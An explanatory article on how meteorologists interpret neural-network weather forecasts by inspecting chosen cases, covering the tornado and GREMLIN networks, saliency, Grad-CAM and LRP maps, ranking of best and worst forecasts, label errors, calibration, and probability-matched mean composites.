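# Explaining neural network forecasts by inspecting chosen cases

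## Forecasting networks, explanation maps and the inspection of chosen cases

Inspecting chosen cases is a way to find out how a neural network arrives at its forecasts. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs with past observations. A trained network can have millions of weights, and reading them reveals almost nothing about why one storm got a high tornado probability and another a low one. Meteorologists therefore study how the network behaves on inputs they have picked for a reason, such as the storms with the worst forecasts, all the winter storms, or one storm with its lightning data erased. A case (or sample) is one input to the network, together with its forecast and the actual outcome, if recorded. A case set is a group of cases that an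 analyst chooses by a stated rule to inspect together.

Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn (2020) systematized the method in *Evaluation, Tuning, and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Working with Images*. They wanted to understand a network in order to find and fix the ways it fails, judge how far to trust it, replace it with something simpler, and perhaps learn new physics from it.

### Two example networks

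Two networks from 2019 and 2020 show the range of tasks. Both are now outdated as forecasting tools. Newer work includes MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Intelligent Tornado Prediction Engine*, which trains deep networks on TorNet, an open dataset. But much of the practice of inspecting chosen cases developed around the two older networks.

The tornado network gives the probability that a storm already on radar will produce a tornado within the next hour. Lagerquist, McGovern and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning on Three-Dimensional Multiscale Data for Next-Hour Tornado Prediction*, trained two versions on two radar archives; the numbers here are for the version trained on GridRad, a gridded composite of US weather radars. One part of the input is a radar image of the 48-km square around the storm, rotated so that the storm moves to the right. The image has 32 by 32 grid points at 12 heights,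 with four quantities at each point: reflectivity (the strength of the echo from rain and hail), spectrum width (how much the air's velocity varies within a small volume), vorticity (rotation) and divergence (air spreading out or, if negative, flowing together). The other part is a sounding, a vertical profile of the air into which the storm is moving, with wind, humidity and temperature at 49 heights up to 12 km, taken from a numerical weather model called the Rapid Refresh. Each case has 49,397 input values in total.

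A case here is one storm cell at one time, so a long-lived storm provides a new case every five minutes. The record of what happened comes from National Weather Service tornado reports, which miss some tornadoes, especially at night and in thinly populated areas.

The network begins with convolutional layers, which slide small windows of weights, called filters, across the grid to produce feature maps. A feature map has large values wherever the local pattern matches its filter. *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part II* (Chase, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a storm from the same tornado data. The storm has a hook echo, a curl in the radar image that forecasters associate with tornadoes, and the large values gather around the hook as the image passes through successive layers. Pooling layers between the convolutional layers coarsen the maps by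 keeping only the largest value in each small block. After the last pooling layer, there are 128 feature maps, each covering the 48-km square with a grid of four cells by four. Dense layers, in which every value feeds every value of the next layer, then combine these maps with features from the sounding and compute the probability.

GREMLIN (GOES Radar Estimation via Machine Learning to Inform NWP) uses data from GOES, a family of American weather satellites, to estimate what a radar would have shown. This is useful because radar coverage of the continental United States has gaps that satellite coverage does not. NWP stands for numerical weather prediction. The input is a scene of 256 by 256 pixels in four channels, three of them infrared and one a map of lightning. The output is an image rather than a single number, and it shows composite reflectivity, the strongest radar echo in the column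 above each pixel. GREMLIN estimates present conditions rather than forecasting future ones, but the same methods of inspection apply. The network has no dense layers. Its pooling layers shrink the scene, later layers enlarge it again, and each output pixel can depend on a window of at most 50 by 50 input pixels.

### Hits, misses and calibration

To turn a probability into a yes-or-no forecast, someone has to set a threshold. Every case then falls into one of four boxes. Here they are with the counts that Lagerquist and colleagues report for the GridRad network on its test year, 2011:

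| | Tornado within the hour | No tornado within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at or above 88.95% | Hit: 2,193 | False alarm: 2,515 |
| Probability below 88.95% | Miss: 2,418 | Correct null: 123,829 |

The odd-looking threshold gave the best critical success index on separate validation data. That index is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. It leaves out the correct nulls, which is sensible when there are so many of them, and in this table it is 0.31. The network caught 48% of the tornadic cases at this threshold, which Lagerquist and colleagues call unacceptably low for such a damaging event. A lower threshold would catch more tornadoes but raise more false alarms.

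The four labels therefore depend on both the network and the threshold. A tornadic storm with a forecast probability of 88% counts as a miss here, but analysts would learn little from it about how the network fails. To find instructive misses, they rank the tornadic cases by probability and start with the lowest. GREMLIN outputs a quantity, so its counterparts to false alarms and misses are gross overestimates and gross underestimates.

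A probability forecast is calibrated if events occur as often as predicted. For example, three in ten storms with a 30% forecast should turn out tornadic. The tornado network's raw output is poorly calibrated. Of the 4,708 cases in the table with forecasts at or above 88.95%, only 47% were tornadic.

Most of the gap probably comes from the training. Tornadic cases made up just 3.52% of the test data, and a network that trains on such a mixture has little incentive to give any storm a high probability. Lagerquist and colleagues therefore filled each training batch half with tornadic and half with non-tornadic cases. The output then fits a world in which every second storm is tornadic. If that were the only distortion, Bayes' rule would undo it:

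$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $p$ is the raw output, $\pi$ the real frequency of the event and $p'$ the corrected probability. With $p=0.8895$ and $\pi=0.0352$, $p'$ is about 0.23, so a storm right at the threshold would have a little under one chance in four of producing a tornado. The correction changes the values a great deal and the order of the cases not at all. A ranking by probability survives it intact, whereas a rule such as "take every case above 90%" picks out quite different storms before and after.

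### Saliency, Grad-CAM and LRP

An explanation map scores how much each location in the input mattered to one forecast. The scoring method needs to be stated because "mattered" can mean several things.

A saliency map is the gradient of the output with respect to each input value. For an output $y$ and input values $x_i$, the score is

$$S_i=\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

at the case in question. A large positive $S_i$ marks a place where a small increase in the input would raise the output quickly. The question behind the map is a what-if: which small changes to this input would raise the output most? Saliency is available for practically any type of network, which helps to explain its popularity. It is also strictly local, since the gradient describes the output only in the immediate neighbourhood of the case.

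Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class-activation mapping, works on a convolutional layer that the analyst chooses. Let $A^k_{uv}$ be the value of that layer's $k$-th feature map at position $(u,v)$, $Z$ the number of positions, and $y^c$ the network's score for class $c$, for instance "tornadic". Then

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{uv}},\qquad G_{uv}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big).$$

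Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight, which is the average effect on the score of raising the map's values. It adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the input. The result is meant to show where the layer holds evidence for the class. Its detail is limited by the layer's resolution, so a four-by-four grid over an area 48 km wide has cells 12 km wide. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn warn that Grad-CAM needs a network with at least one dense layer, which rules out GREMLIN, and that software will often return a map anyway. The formula itself requires only a gradient, but it averages that gradient over the whole feature map, which suits a score for the whole image far better than a value at one pixel.

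Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the output value and passes it backwards, layer by layer, sharing it out at every step. Suppose neuron $k$ in one layer has relevance $R_k$, and neuron $j$ in the layer before it has activation $a_j$ and feeds $k$ through the weight $w_{jk}$. In the basic rule,

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{i} a_i w_{ik}}\,R_k .$$

LRP passes each neuron's relevance back to the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed, so the input scores add up to the output value, biases aside. These scores show which parts of the input that value came from. The rule has several variants. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn used one that counts only the positive products $a_j w_{jk}$, so its maps cannot show evidence that lowered the output.

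A network with two inputs, lightning $x_1$ and cloud coldness $x_2$, and the output $y=5x_1+x_2$ shows how LRP differs from saliency. Suppose a storm has no lightning, so that $x_1=0$, and $x_2=3$. Saliency gives 5 for lightning and 1 for cloud, because adding lightning would raise the output fastest. LRP gives 0 for lightning and 3 for cloud, because all of the output came from the cloud. Neither map is wrong. The two methods differed similarly on GREMLIN, where saliency highlighted the lightning channel in nearly every case and LRP also highlighted the cloud features.

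Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn found LRP the most informative method in all their applications, but this was the experience of one group and its collaborators. At the time, they knew of nobody else using LRP in meteorology, and LRP software covered only a few network types. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (Narayanan and Bergen, 2026) cites later climate studies in which different methods gave conflicting explanations of the same forecast.

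Saliency and LRP explain one output neuron at a time, and by default the software picks the neuron with the highest value. In a classifier, that neuron represents the class the network predicted, which is usually what the analyst wants to explain. In GREMLIN, which produces an image, it is the pixel with the strongest estimated echo. The user has to specify the pixel of interest, and the software doesn't warn users who forget.

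### Scores for a whole dataset

All three maps explain one forecast. Other methods score a predictor over the whole dataset, and permutation importance is the best known of them. The analyst measures the network's skill $s$ on many cases, shuffles the values of one predictor $j$ among the cases, and measures the skill again:

$$I_j=s_{\text{original}}-s_{\text{shuffled }j}.$$

For GREMLIN, this would mean keeping each scene's infrared images but replacing its lightning map with one from another scene. If the network's skill drops sharply, it depends on the lightning data. If its skill barely changes, either the network makes little use of the lightning data or the other channels contain much the same information.

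The result is one number per predictor, averaged over all the weather in the dataset. Such an average could not show that lightning dominates the estimate near active storms but does not affect it elsewhere. An explanation map could, but only for a single case, which may be a fluke. Researchers call the first kind of explanation global and the second local. A well-chosen set of cases lies between the two, large enough to show a repeated pattern and narrow enough to tie that pattern to a particular kind of weather.

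### The other meaning of "case-based"

In much of the artificial-intelligence literature, "case-based" describes a system that itself works from stored cases. Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon (2025), in *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning*, describe the classical form as a four-phase cycle in which the system retrieves past cases similar to the new problem, reuses their solutions, revises them to fit, and retains the result for next time. Prototype networks apply this idea in deep learning. Narayanan and Bergen's network learns a set of typical patterns for each input channel and ties each pattern to a patch of a real training example. For a new input, it computes how closely any part of the input resembles each prototype, and a weighted sum of these similarities decides the class. Because the prediction depends only on these similarities, the list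 of best-matching prototypes also serves as the explanation. Case inspection differs in that it works with a network of any design. An analyst picks the cases, usually after training, and the network does not use the selection.

### From a case set to a tested hypothesis

In Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn's procedure, the analyst chooses a set of cases and examines their inputs, outputs and explanation maps. For a set of failures, Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn suggest asking whether the cases have anything obvious in common, such as a meteorological reason they would be hard to forecast, and whether the network used sensible parts of the input. The analyst uses the answers to form a hypothesis about how the network works, then designs an experiment to test it. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn leave the interpretation to a meteorologist and a machine-learning expert working together, rather than to software,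 and expect the process to take many rounds.

The experiment tests a strategy that a map can only suggest. LRP maps for GREMLIN showed high relevance along the edges of cold cloud, but they did not establish whether a sharper edge raises the estimated echo. Real storms are poorly suited to answering that question because they differ in so many other ways. In a workshop abstract, Ebert-Uphoff, Hilburn and Lee compare the visualization tools to a biologist's microscope, one instrument within an inquiry that the scientist still has to run.

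Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn describe six ways of making a set, ordered from the most automatic to the one that needs the most expertise and effort.

1. Take the biggest successes and failures. A program can pull these out by comparing forecasts with observations.
2. Group the cases by true class or value: tornadic and non-tornadic, or low, medium and high observed reflectivity. A rare class needs a look of its own, because poor performance on it barely shows in an overall average.
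3. Group them by a single meteorological property that an expert suspects of making a difference, such as latitude, season, time of day or the strength of the storm. A map of skill by location sometimes reveals that the network lacks an input it needs.
4. Cluster the inputs. Some regimes, that is, recurring types of weather situation, have no simple measure to sort by, and an algorithm can group similar scenes instead, for example by type of cloud.
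5. Modify real inputs. One can erase all the lightning from a GREMLIN case and leave the infrared channels alone. Whether to put in zeros or random values depends on the application, and the meteorologist should decide.
6. Create synthetic inputs from scratch, such as an artificial thunderstorm cloud in which only one property varies. This gives the most control. It is also the hardest to do well, and for some applications it is probably impossible.

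The preprint of the article, Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn's *Evaluation, Tuning and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Meteorological Applications* (2020), has the same six in the same order. In the published version, GREMLIN's input window is 50 by 50 pixels instead of 48 by 48, and what the preprint describes as areas of high cloud density are described as cold cloud tops. The emphasis also shifts slightly. The preprint presents breaking interpretation down into individual steps as a contribution of its own, while the journal version puts more weight on repeated discovery, with a meteorologist in charge at every stage.

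Of the six ways to choose cases, only ranking by success and failure selects them strictly by how well the network did. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn advise starting with it, reasoning that extreme behaviour tends to give the biggest clues. Choosing cases this way also requires the least knowledge of weather, although examining the chosen storms requires more.

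## Ranking cases by forecast outcome

Lagerquist and colleagues ranked the test cases of both versions of the tornado network and drew four sets of 100 storms from each. The procedure is short:

1. Run the trained network on test data that played no part in its training.
2. Split the cases into those with a tornado in the next hour and those without.
3. Sort each half by forecast probability.
4. Take 100 cases from each end of each list. The tornadic list yields the best hits at the top and the worst misses at the bottom. The non-tornadic list yields the worst false alarms at the top and the best correct nulls at the bottom.
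5. While working inward from the end of a list, skip any storm that has already supplied a case.

Each storm yields a new case every five minutes, and the label covers the next hour, so a single tornado can make a dozen successive images of its storm tornadic cases. Those images are nearly identical, so the network gives them similar probabilities and they end up close together in the ranking. Without step 5, nine long-lived storms could fill a set of 100, and a feature common to the whole set might only reflect conditions on one afternoon. Lagerquist and colleagues count two images as showing the same storm if any chain of splits and mergers connects them.

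For the misses, the rule keeps each storm's lowest-probability image. If a storm strengthens before its tornado, this will usually be an early image, from up to an hour before the tornado. The network may well have given the same storm a high probability half an hour later.

The rule also does not remove every kind of duplication. Of the 100 best correct nulls in the GridRad data, 19 were separate storms in the outer rainbands of Hurricane Irene. An analyst could allow only one case per day or per weather system, but would then have to accept less extreme cases.

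The four sets are slightly older than the 2020 article. Lagerquist, McGovern and colleagues defined them the same way in a conference poster, *Interpretation of Deep-learning Models for Prediction of Tornadogenesis*, for an earlier network that forecast tornado formation.

### The tornado network's best and worst forecasts

The second version of the network used MYRORSS, an archive that merges data from the same national radars as GridRad but processes them differently. Its radar image has grid points 375 metres apart instead of 1.5 km, and it has reflectivity at 12 heights plus two layers of azimuthal shear, a measure of rotation. MYRORSS covers every day, whereas the GridRad data come mainly from days with at least one tornado. Lagerquist and colleagues tested both versions on 2011, the one year the archives share.

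| | GridRad version | MYRORSS version |
|---|---|---|
| Storm images in the test | 130,955 | 4,159,577 |
| Share with a tornado within the hour | 3.52% | 0.24% |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Critical success index | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Share of tornadic cases caught | 48% | 27% |

AUC, the area under the receiver-operating-characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn tornadic case gets a higher probability than a randomly drawn non-tornadic one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The MYRORSS version has the higher AUC but the lower critical success index, and Lagerquist and colleagues attribute both results to the data. A year-round archive includes many storms that are very unlikely to produce a tornado, such as midwinter storms, and these are easy to rank below the tornadic ones, which raises AUC. But tornadic cases are so rare among the millions of images that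 even a small rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than hits, which lowers the critical success index.

The four sets nevertheless came out much the same for both versions. The probabilities below are means of the raw output over each set.

| Set | GridRad | MYRORSS | Storms in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hits | 99.2% | 99.6% | Strongly rotating supercells |
| Worst false alarms | 98.8% | 99.6% | Strongly rotating supercells |
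| Worst misses | 8.6% | 11.9% | Mostly cells within lines of storms, some young supercells |
| Best correct nulls | 0.004% | 0.04% | Mostly weak cells within large storm clusters |

Supercells, which are storms with a long-lived rotating updraft, produce most tornadoes. The best hits had strong echoes and strong rotation at all heights. Air flowed together near the ground and spread out aloft, as it does around a powerful updraft. These storms also had a hook echo at low levels and no neighbouring storm close to the right or rear flank. The worst false alarms shared nearly all of these features, and the lack of a hook echo was one of the few visible differences.

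The worst misses were shallow, stretched-out storms with weaker echoes and less rotation. Lagerquist and colleagues looked through all 100 and found two kinds. The more common kind was in a quasi-linear convective system, a long line of storms where tornadoes are notoriously hard to forecast. The others were weak at forecast time but intensified quickly enough to produce a tornado within the hour. These descriptions come partly from inspecting individual cases and partly from composites, which are average maps of each set.

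The soundings differed less than the radar images. Hits, misses and false alarms all had unstable air and winds that turned sharply with height, though the misses had cooler, drier air near the ground and weaker winds aloft. Lagerquist and colleagues infer that the radar image generally affects the forecast more than the sounding does. That is reasonable, because hits and misses got very different forecasts in fairly similar air, but shuffling the soundings among the storms would test it directly.

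Only the best correct nulls differ clearly between the two archives. In MYRORSS, the soundings for these cases had a much stronger layer of warm air over cool air, which suppresses storms, and much less moisture near the ground. MYRORSS has over four million non-tornadic images, so its ranking includes more extreme cases. How extreme the 100 best or worst cases are therefore depends on the size of the archive as well as the network.

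Lagerquist and colleagues take the agreement between the two versions as a sign that the patterns are general. The versions differ in architecture, one convolving in three dimensions and the other in two, but they share a test year, a set of tornado reports and a source of soundings. Their agreement could therefore still result from a peculiarity of 2011 or of the reports.

Hits and false alarms can be expected to look alike, because both sets consist of the storms with the highest forecast probabilities, divided only by whether a tornado occurred. If the network gives high probabilities mainly to one type of storm, both sets will show that type. The small differences between the sets are more informative. Among storms with nearly the same forecast, the hook missing from the false alarms was associated with the outcome, so the network may be making too little use of it. In MYRORSS, however,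 the hook was much fainter even among the best hits.

### Unreported tornadoes among the false alarms

A false alarm could also be a correct forecast of a tornado that nobody reported. Lagerquist and colleagues rejected this explanation for two reasons. Most of the storms occurred in the evening and near towns, where people were likely to notice a tornado. Also, 76 of the 100 GridRad storms had a tornado warning from the National Weather Service, which generally looks for reports afterwards to verify its warnings.

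The argument is good for the 76 storms with warnings and weaker for the other 24. In MYRORSS, only 47 of the 100 storms had warnings, so the other 53 had no warning to verify. The argument is also not a direct check, which would require examining damage evidence for each storm.

There is a general reason to expect wrong labels in this set. Suppose that storms with a given forecast really produce tornadoes with probability $p$, and that a fraction $m$ of tornadoes never enters the record, whatever the forecast. Among the storms recorded as non-tornadic, the share with a wrong label is then

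$$\frac{pm}{pm+(1-p)}.$$

Suppose the record misses one tornado in ten. Among storms with a 1% chance of a tornado, about 0.1% of the recorded non-events are mislabelled. That share rises to 9% for storms with a 50% chance, 47% at 90%, and 91% at 99%. The better the forecasts, the more errors in the record appear at the top of the false-alarm list. Label errors can therefore dominate a network's worst set even when their overall rate is modest.

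The opposite error, labeling a non-tornadic storm as tornadic, is concentrated among the misses. Among 20,000 storms with a true 1% chance of a tornado, mislabeling one non-tornadic storm in a thousand adds about 20 spurious misses to the 200 real ones. Such errors can arise when a program assigns a reported tornado to a storm. Lagerquist and colleagues link each tornado to the nearest storm within 10 km and then trace that storm backwards and forwards in time. They discard storms that merge into a tornadic one, because it is unclear which storm was responsible. They checked for label errors among the false alarms but not among the misses.

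Lagerquist and colleagues also tested the network on strong tornadoes alone, which rarely go unreported because they last longer and do more damage. The share of tornadic cases the network caught rose from 48% to 65% for GridRad and from 27% to 48% for MYRORSS. They attribute the increase to both more accurate labels and the clearer radar signatures of strong tornadoes. The test cannot separate these two effects, and it does not correct the false alarm count, since any storm with an unreported tornado still counts as non-tornadic.

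By contrast, Veillette, Kurdzo and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Tornado Detection and Prediction*, deliberately included storms in TorNet that had a tornado warning but no confirmed tornado, since a network trained without such difficult cases may detect tornadoes too readily. These storms make up about a third of the non-tornadic samples, or some 63,000 of the dataset's 203,133 samples. The worst false alarms of a network trained on TorNet will probably come largely from this group, and a comparison with the GridRad set would have to allow for that. The non-tornadic label still means only that nobody confirmed a tornado, so some of these storms may have produced one.

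After setting aside unreported tornadoes, Lagerquist and colleagues offer two other explanations for the false alarms. First, tornadoes are usually about 100 metres across, too small for either radar grid to show, so two storms can look alike in the input but differ in the detail that matters. Second, the label divides a continuum into two classes. A funnel cloud that stops just short of the ground counts as no tornado, even though it may differ little from one that touches down for a few seconds and counts as a tornado. The one-hour limit is also a sharp cutoff, so a case is labelled non-tornadic if the tornado comes 61 minutes after the forecast.

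### Bad luck

Some failures need no explanation at all. Imagine a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 20,000 storms a 1% chance each and never gives any storm less. About 200 of them will produce tornadoes. If the storms are independent, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{20{,}000\times 0.01\times 0.99}\approx 14,$$

so the number will almost certainly lie between 150 and 250. An analyst who collects the 100 worst misses can fill the set from these storms alone, and every forecast in it was right. Tornadoes simply followed in one case out of a hundred, as the forecaster said they would.

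A rough calculation suggests that luck could have played a large part in the GridRad sets too. Correcting for the half-tornadic training batches turns the 8.6% average forecast of the worst misses into about 0.34%. At that rate, some 29,000 storm images would be enough to produce 100 tornadic ones by chance, and the test data hold 130,955. The same correction turns a raw forecast of 98.8% into about 75%, so about one in four storms with that forecast should produce no tornado. These figures assume that the balanced batches were the only distortion, and they ignore the limit of one image per storm. Although they do not show that luck explains the sets, they do show that a false alarm with a raw forecast of 98.8% is a much smaller error than it sounds.

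A better check uses all the cases with low forecasts rather than the 100 worst. If $p_i$ is the calibrated probability for case $i$, the expected number of events among the cases below some cutoff $t$ is

$$E(t)=\sum_{i:\,p_i<t}p_i .$$

The analyst compares the expected number of tornadoes with the number that occurred. If the forecaster's 20,000 storms were expected to produce 200 tornadoes but produced 600, the forecasts were too low, and the misses would be worth studying to find out why. If the storms produced about 200, the forecasts were right on average.

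Forecasts that are right on average can still be flawed. Suppose that 3,000 of the 20,000 storms belonged to lines and produced 150 tornadoes, a rate of 5%, while the other 17,000 produced 50, a rate of 0.3%. The total is still 200, so the calibration still looks perfect. But the forecaster has failed to distinguish two very different groups, and three quarters of the misses are in lines.

An analyst can find such a fault by comparing the misses with non-events that got the same forecast. In this example, lines account for 75% of the misses but only 14% of the matching non-events, which suggests that the network may give storms in lines too low a probability. If lines made up 75% of both groups, an analyst could learn nothing about the network from their frequency among the misses. Lagerquist and colleagues compare the worst misses, whose average forecast was 8.6%, with the best correct nulls,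 whose average forecast was 0.004%. That comparison shows how cases with low forecasts differ from cases with minute ones, but not whether storms in lines get lower probabilities than they should.

### Missing information

A forecast can also fail because the input lacked information the network needed, as two cases from a satellite network show. *Physically Explainable Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Using GOES-16 Satellite Observations* (Fan, Greybush and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that forecasts convective initiation, the first appearance of a storm-strength radar echo where there was none shortly before. The network uses seven infrared channels over a 48-km square. It correctly forecasts over 90% of events ten minutes ahead, and its main weakness is false alarms.

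In the miss that Fan and colleagues examine, high cirrus cloud from an older storm covered much of the scene and largely hid the cloud growing underneath. The network's probability stayed below 0.3 from 30 to 10 minutes before the event. In the false alarm, the network gave a high probability when a cloud drifted into the centre of the scene without developing into a new storm. Each forecast used an image from a single moment, so the network could not follow the cloud over time. They suggest that changes in cloud-top temperature could help with both kinds of failure.

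In the cirrus case, a logistic regression, a much simpler model with the same input, gave the event a probability above 0.6 over the same period. Fan and colleagues think this model responds mainly to how cold the coldest pixels are and how many of them there are. Cirrus is very cold, so the simpler model probably reached the right answer by responding to the wrong type of cloud. A list of best hits can include correct forecasts made for the wrong reason, and the ranking does not identify them.

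Fan and colleagues chose these cases by hand and say that the selection does not cover the variety in the data. The cases are best read as explanations of individual failures, not as evidence of how common each kind of failure is.

There is no sharp line between missing information and bad luck. Whether a storm produces a tornado may look like chance in a radar image with 1.5-km spacing, but much less so with an instrument that can resolve the circulation near the ground. Supplying missing information requires a new input rather than further training on the old ones. A model fault, in the narrower sense, is a failure to use a cue that the input does contain. To establish one, the analyst must find an input feature that separates events from non-events with the same forecast, then show that changing that feature changes the output in the wrong way or not at all.

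### Networks that output quantities or images

If the network forecasts a quantity, the analyst ranks cases by signed error,

$$e_i=\hat y_i-y_i ,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the forecast and $y_i$ the observation. The largest positive errors are the gross overestimates and the largest negative ones the gross underestimates. The sign is worth keeping because the two usually have different causes. Successes are harder to choose. The smallest errors often belong to cases where nothing happened and the network forecast nothing, so it makes sense to look for successes only among cases with something to forecast.

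Large underestimates can also be trivial in their way. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn found that GREMLIN, when they trained it to minimize the plain squared error, put strong radar echoes far too low because such echoes were rare in the training data. A ranking of that version by signed error would have returned little more than a list of the strongest storms. They corrected much of the problem by weighting each pixel's squared error by

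$$w(y)=e^{\,b\,y^{c}},$$

which makes an error at a strong echo cost more. They trained 45 networks with different values of $b$ and $c$ and kept the one with the best balance between over- and underestimation. After a correction like this, the underestimates that remain are more likely to have something specific in common.

For a network that produces images, the analyst can score single pixels or whole images. Single pixels can still be classed as hits or misses, according to whether each exceeds a chosen echo strength in the estimate and in the observation. Scoring pixels also identifies the exact output value that an explanation map should explain. But neighbouring pixels are as alike as successive images of one storm, so the analyst again needs a rule such as one pixel per storm.

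The usual score for a whole image is the root-mean-square error over its $P$ pixels:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}_i=\sqrt{\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left(\hat y_{ip}-y_{ip}\right)^2}.$$

Pixel-by-pixel scores penalize a misplaced storm twice. If the network forecasts a storm perfectly but puts it 10 km too far east, the error counts once where the storm should have been and once where it should not. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Other scores penalize such shifts less. The Wasserstein distance, which Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn recommend considering, measures how far one would have to move the contents of one image to turn it into the other. The choice of score determines which cases rank as the worst, so switching scores may change which weather an analyst studies.

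### Hazard networks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still rank cases this way. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Probabilistic Nowcasting of Radar Reflectivity in Tornadic Storms*, Erickson, McGovern and Hill (2026) trained a network to forecast the radar image over the 30 minutes after a tornado forms. They computed the RMSE for each test case and made composites of the inputs for the 25 cases with the lowest error and the 25 with the highest. The high-error cases are those where the network forecast the evolution of the storm's echo least accurately. They are not missed tornadoes or false alarms, because every storm in the dataset produced a tornado.

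Erickson and colleagues used their own version of the one-per-storm rule. To enlarge the dataset, they made four samples of each case, one centred on the tornado's starting point and three shifted at random. They ranked only the centred samples so that the storm's position in the image would not affect the result, which also keeps near copies out of the sets. By a rough count, this leaves some 770 test cases, so each set of 25 holds about 3% of them, a far larger share than the tornado network's sets of 100.

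Across the whole test set, the network tended to forecast echoes above 30 dBZ slightly too low, and its mean absolute error roughly doubled over the half hour, from about 3 to just over 6 dBZ, as the forecasts became blurred. Scenes with widespread strong echoes can therefore reach a higher RMSE than scenes with a small isolated storm, so any difference between the best and worst composites may partly reflect how much echo there was to forecast. Erickson and colleagues ranked the cases by RMSE, although they used a neighbourhood score that avoids the double penalty when they compared their network with a conventional weather model.

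The four outcome sets are harder to build for AI models that forecast weather over large areas. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts of high-impact weather, scores severe-storm forecasts by counting hits and misses between the predicted area of severe weather and storm reports. Its stated reason is that current AI models lack the resolution to fill all four boxes of the usual table. It also computes a false-alarm ratio, but over a region on days with severe weather. Without individual non-tornadic storms in the forecast, researchers cannot select the 100 worst false alarms.

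Other recent work relies on a single chosen case. *Physical Scales Matter* (2025) examines two networks' two-hour forecasts for a thunderstorm complex over the Adriatic on 2 August 2019. It focuses on one pixel that one network correctly marked as a thunderstorm and the other missed. The wind was carrying the storms east at 22.2 metres per second, or about 160 km in two hours, so an input window that reaches less far upwind cannot contain the approaching storm. The case mostly fits the article's argument about window size, but for a few pixels the network gave no confident forecast even though the most intense part of the storm lay just inside the edge of the window.

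Comparing two networks on the same storm has an advantage over ranking one network's errors, because the weather, label and outcome are identical for both. Label errors and bad luck can still determine which network looks right in a single case, but over many cases they are less likely to be mistaken for a weakness of one network. An analyst could also choose these cases by rule, sorting the events by the difference between the two forecast probabilities and inspecting both ends of the list.

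## Averaging a set of cases and testing the averaged explanation

One of the tornado network's case sets contains 100 storms, each with 48 radar maps and 48 saliency maps. That is too much for a person to take in at once, so analysts average the inputs or the explanation maps across a case set into a composite. Averaging can hide disagreement among the cases, and an averaged explanation can look convincing for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned.

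### Why a simple mean blurs storms

A simple mean averages the values at each grid point over all the cases. This works well if the feature of interest is always in the same place, but a storm's core isn't, even after the analyst has centred and rotated every image. Suppose a grid point lies inside the core, at 60 dBZ, in 30 of 100 storms and outside it, at 20 dBZ, in the other 70. The mean there is 32 dBZ. Although every storm has a 60-dBZ core, the composite may have only a broad area of moderate echo that resembles none of the storms. A hook echo is lost even more easily because it is only a few kilometres across.

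McGovern, Lagerquist and colleagues (2019), in *Making the Black Box More Transparent*, first tried simple means and found the resulting storms unrealistic for this reason. They switched to the probability-matched mean, which Elizabeth Ebert proposed in 2001 for combining several rainfall forecasts for the same time. Averaging such forecasts distorts the rain intensities, and *On the filtering properties of ensemble averaging for storm-scale precipitation forecasts* describes Ebert's method as an empirical way to correct them.

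### The probability-matched mean

The method takes the spatial pattern from the simple mean and the values from the individual cases. For $n$ cases on a grid of $m$ points:

1. Compute the simple mean at each grid point, and rank the grid points from the highest mean to the lowest.
2. Pool all $n\times m$ values from all the cases and sort them from highest to lowest.
3. Keep every $n$-th value, starting with the highest. This leaves $m$ values, one for each grid point.
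4. Put the highest remaining value at the grid point with the highest mean, the second highest at the point with the second-highest mean, and so on.

If $v_{(1)}\ge v_{(2)}\ge\dots\ge v_{(nm)}$ are the sorted values and $r(g)$ is the rank of grid point $g$, the result is

$$\mathrm{PMM}(g)=v_{\left((r(g)-1)\,n+1\right)} .$$

Two storms on a grid of four cells have reflectivities of [0, 60, 20, 0] and [0, 30, 60, 0] dBZ. Their simple mean is [0, 45, 40, 0], which loses the 60-dBZ peak that both storms have. Pooling and sorting the values gives 60, 60, 30, 20, 0, 0, 0, 0, and keeping every second one, starting with the first, leaves 60, 30, 0, 0. The cell with the highest mean gets the highest of these values, so the second cell gets 60, the third gets 30, and the outer cells get 0. The resulting probability-matched mean, [0, 60, 30, 0], looks like a real storm.

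The composite also looks more like the first storm than the second, whose peak was in the third cell. The method restores the range of values but not how the storms differed. If a case set is half one type of storm and half another, the composite still shows a single storm.

The starting point in step 3 is a convention. Starting with the second value would have put 20 in the third cell instead of 30. With 100 storms on a 32-by-32 grid, there are 102,400 values, and the starting point matters mainly at the top of the range, where one extreme storm can set the peak of the whole composite. An analyst also has to pool each quantity, such as reflectivity or rotation, separately because the units differ, so the strongest echo and the strongest rotation in a composite can come from different storms.

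The stretching has a worse side effect on explanation maps, because it can hide disagreement between cases. If 100 saliency maps contain only unrelated noise, the noise in their simple mean is typically a tenth as large as in a single map, and this faintness is a sign that the maps disagree. The probability-matched mean loses that sign because it stretches the leftover noise back to full strength. An analyst who wants to know how far the cases agree needs to look at the simple mean as well.

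McGovern and colleagues compared their composites with the maps of individual storms and found them conceptually similar, so they were not too worried that averaging had introduced artefacts. They planned to add a local version of the method.

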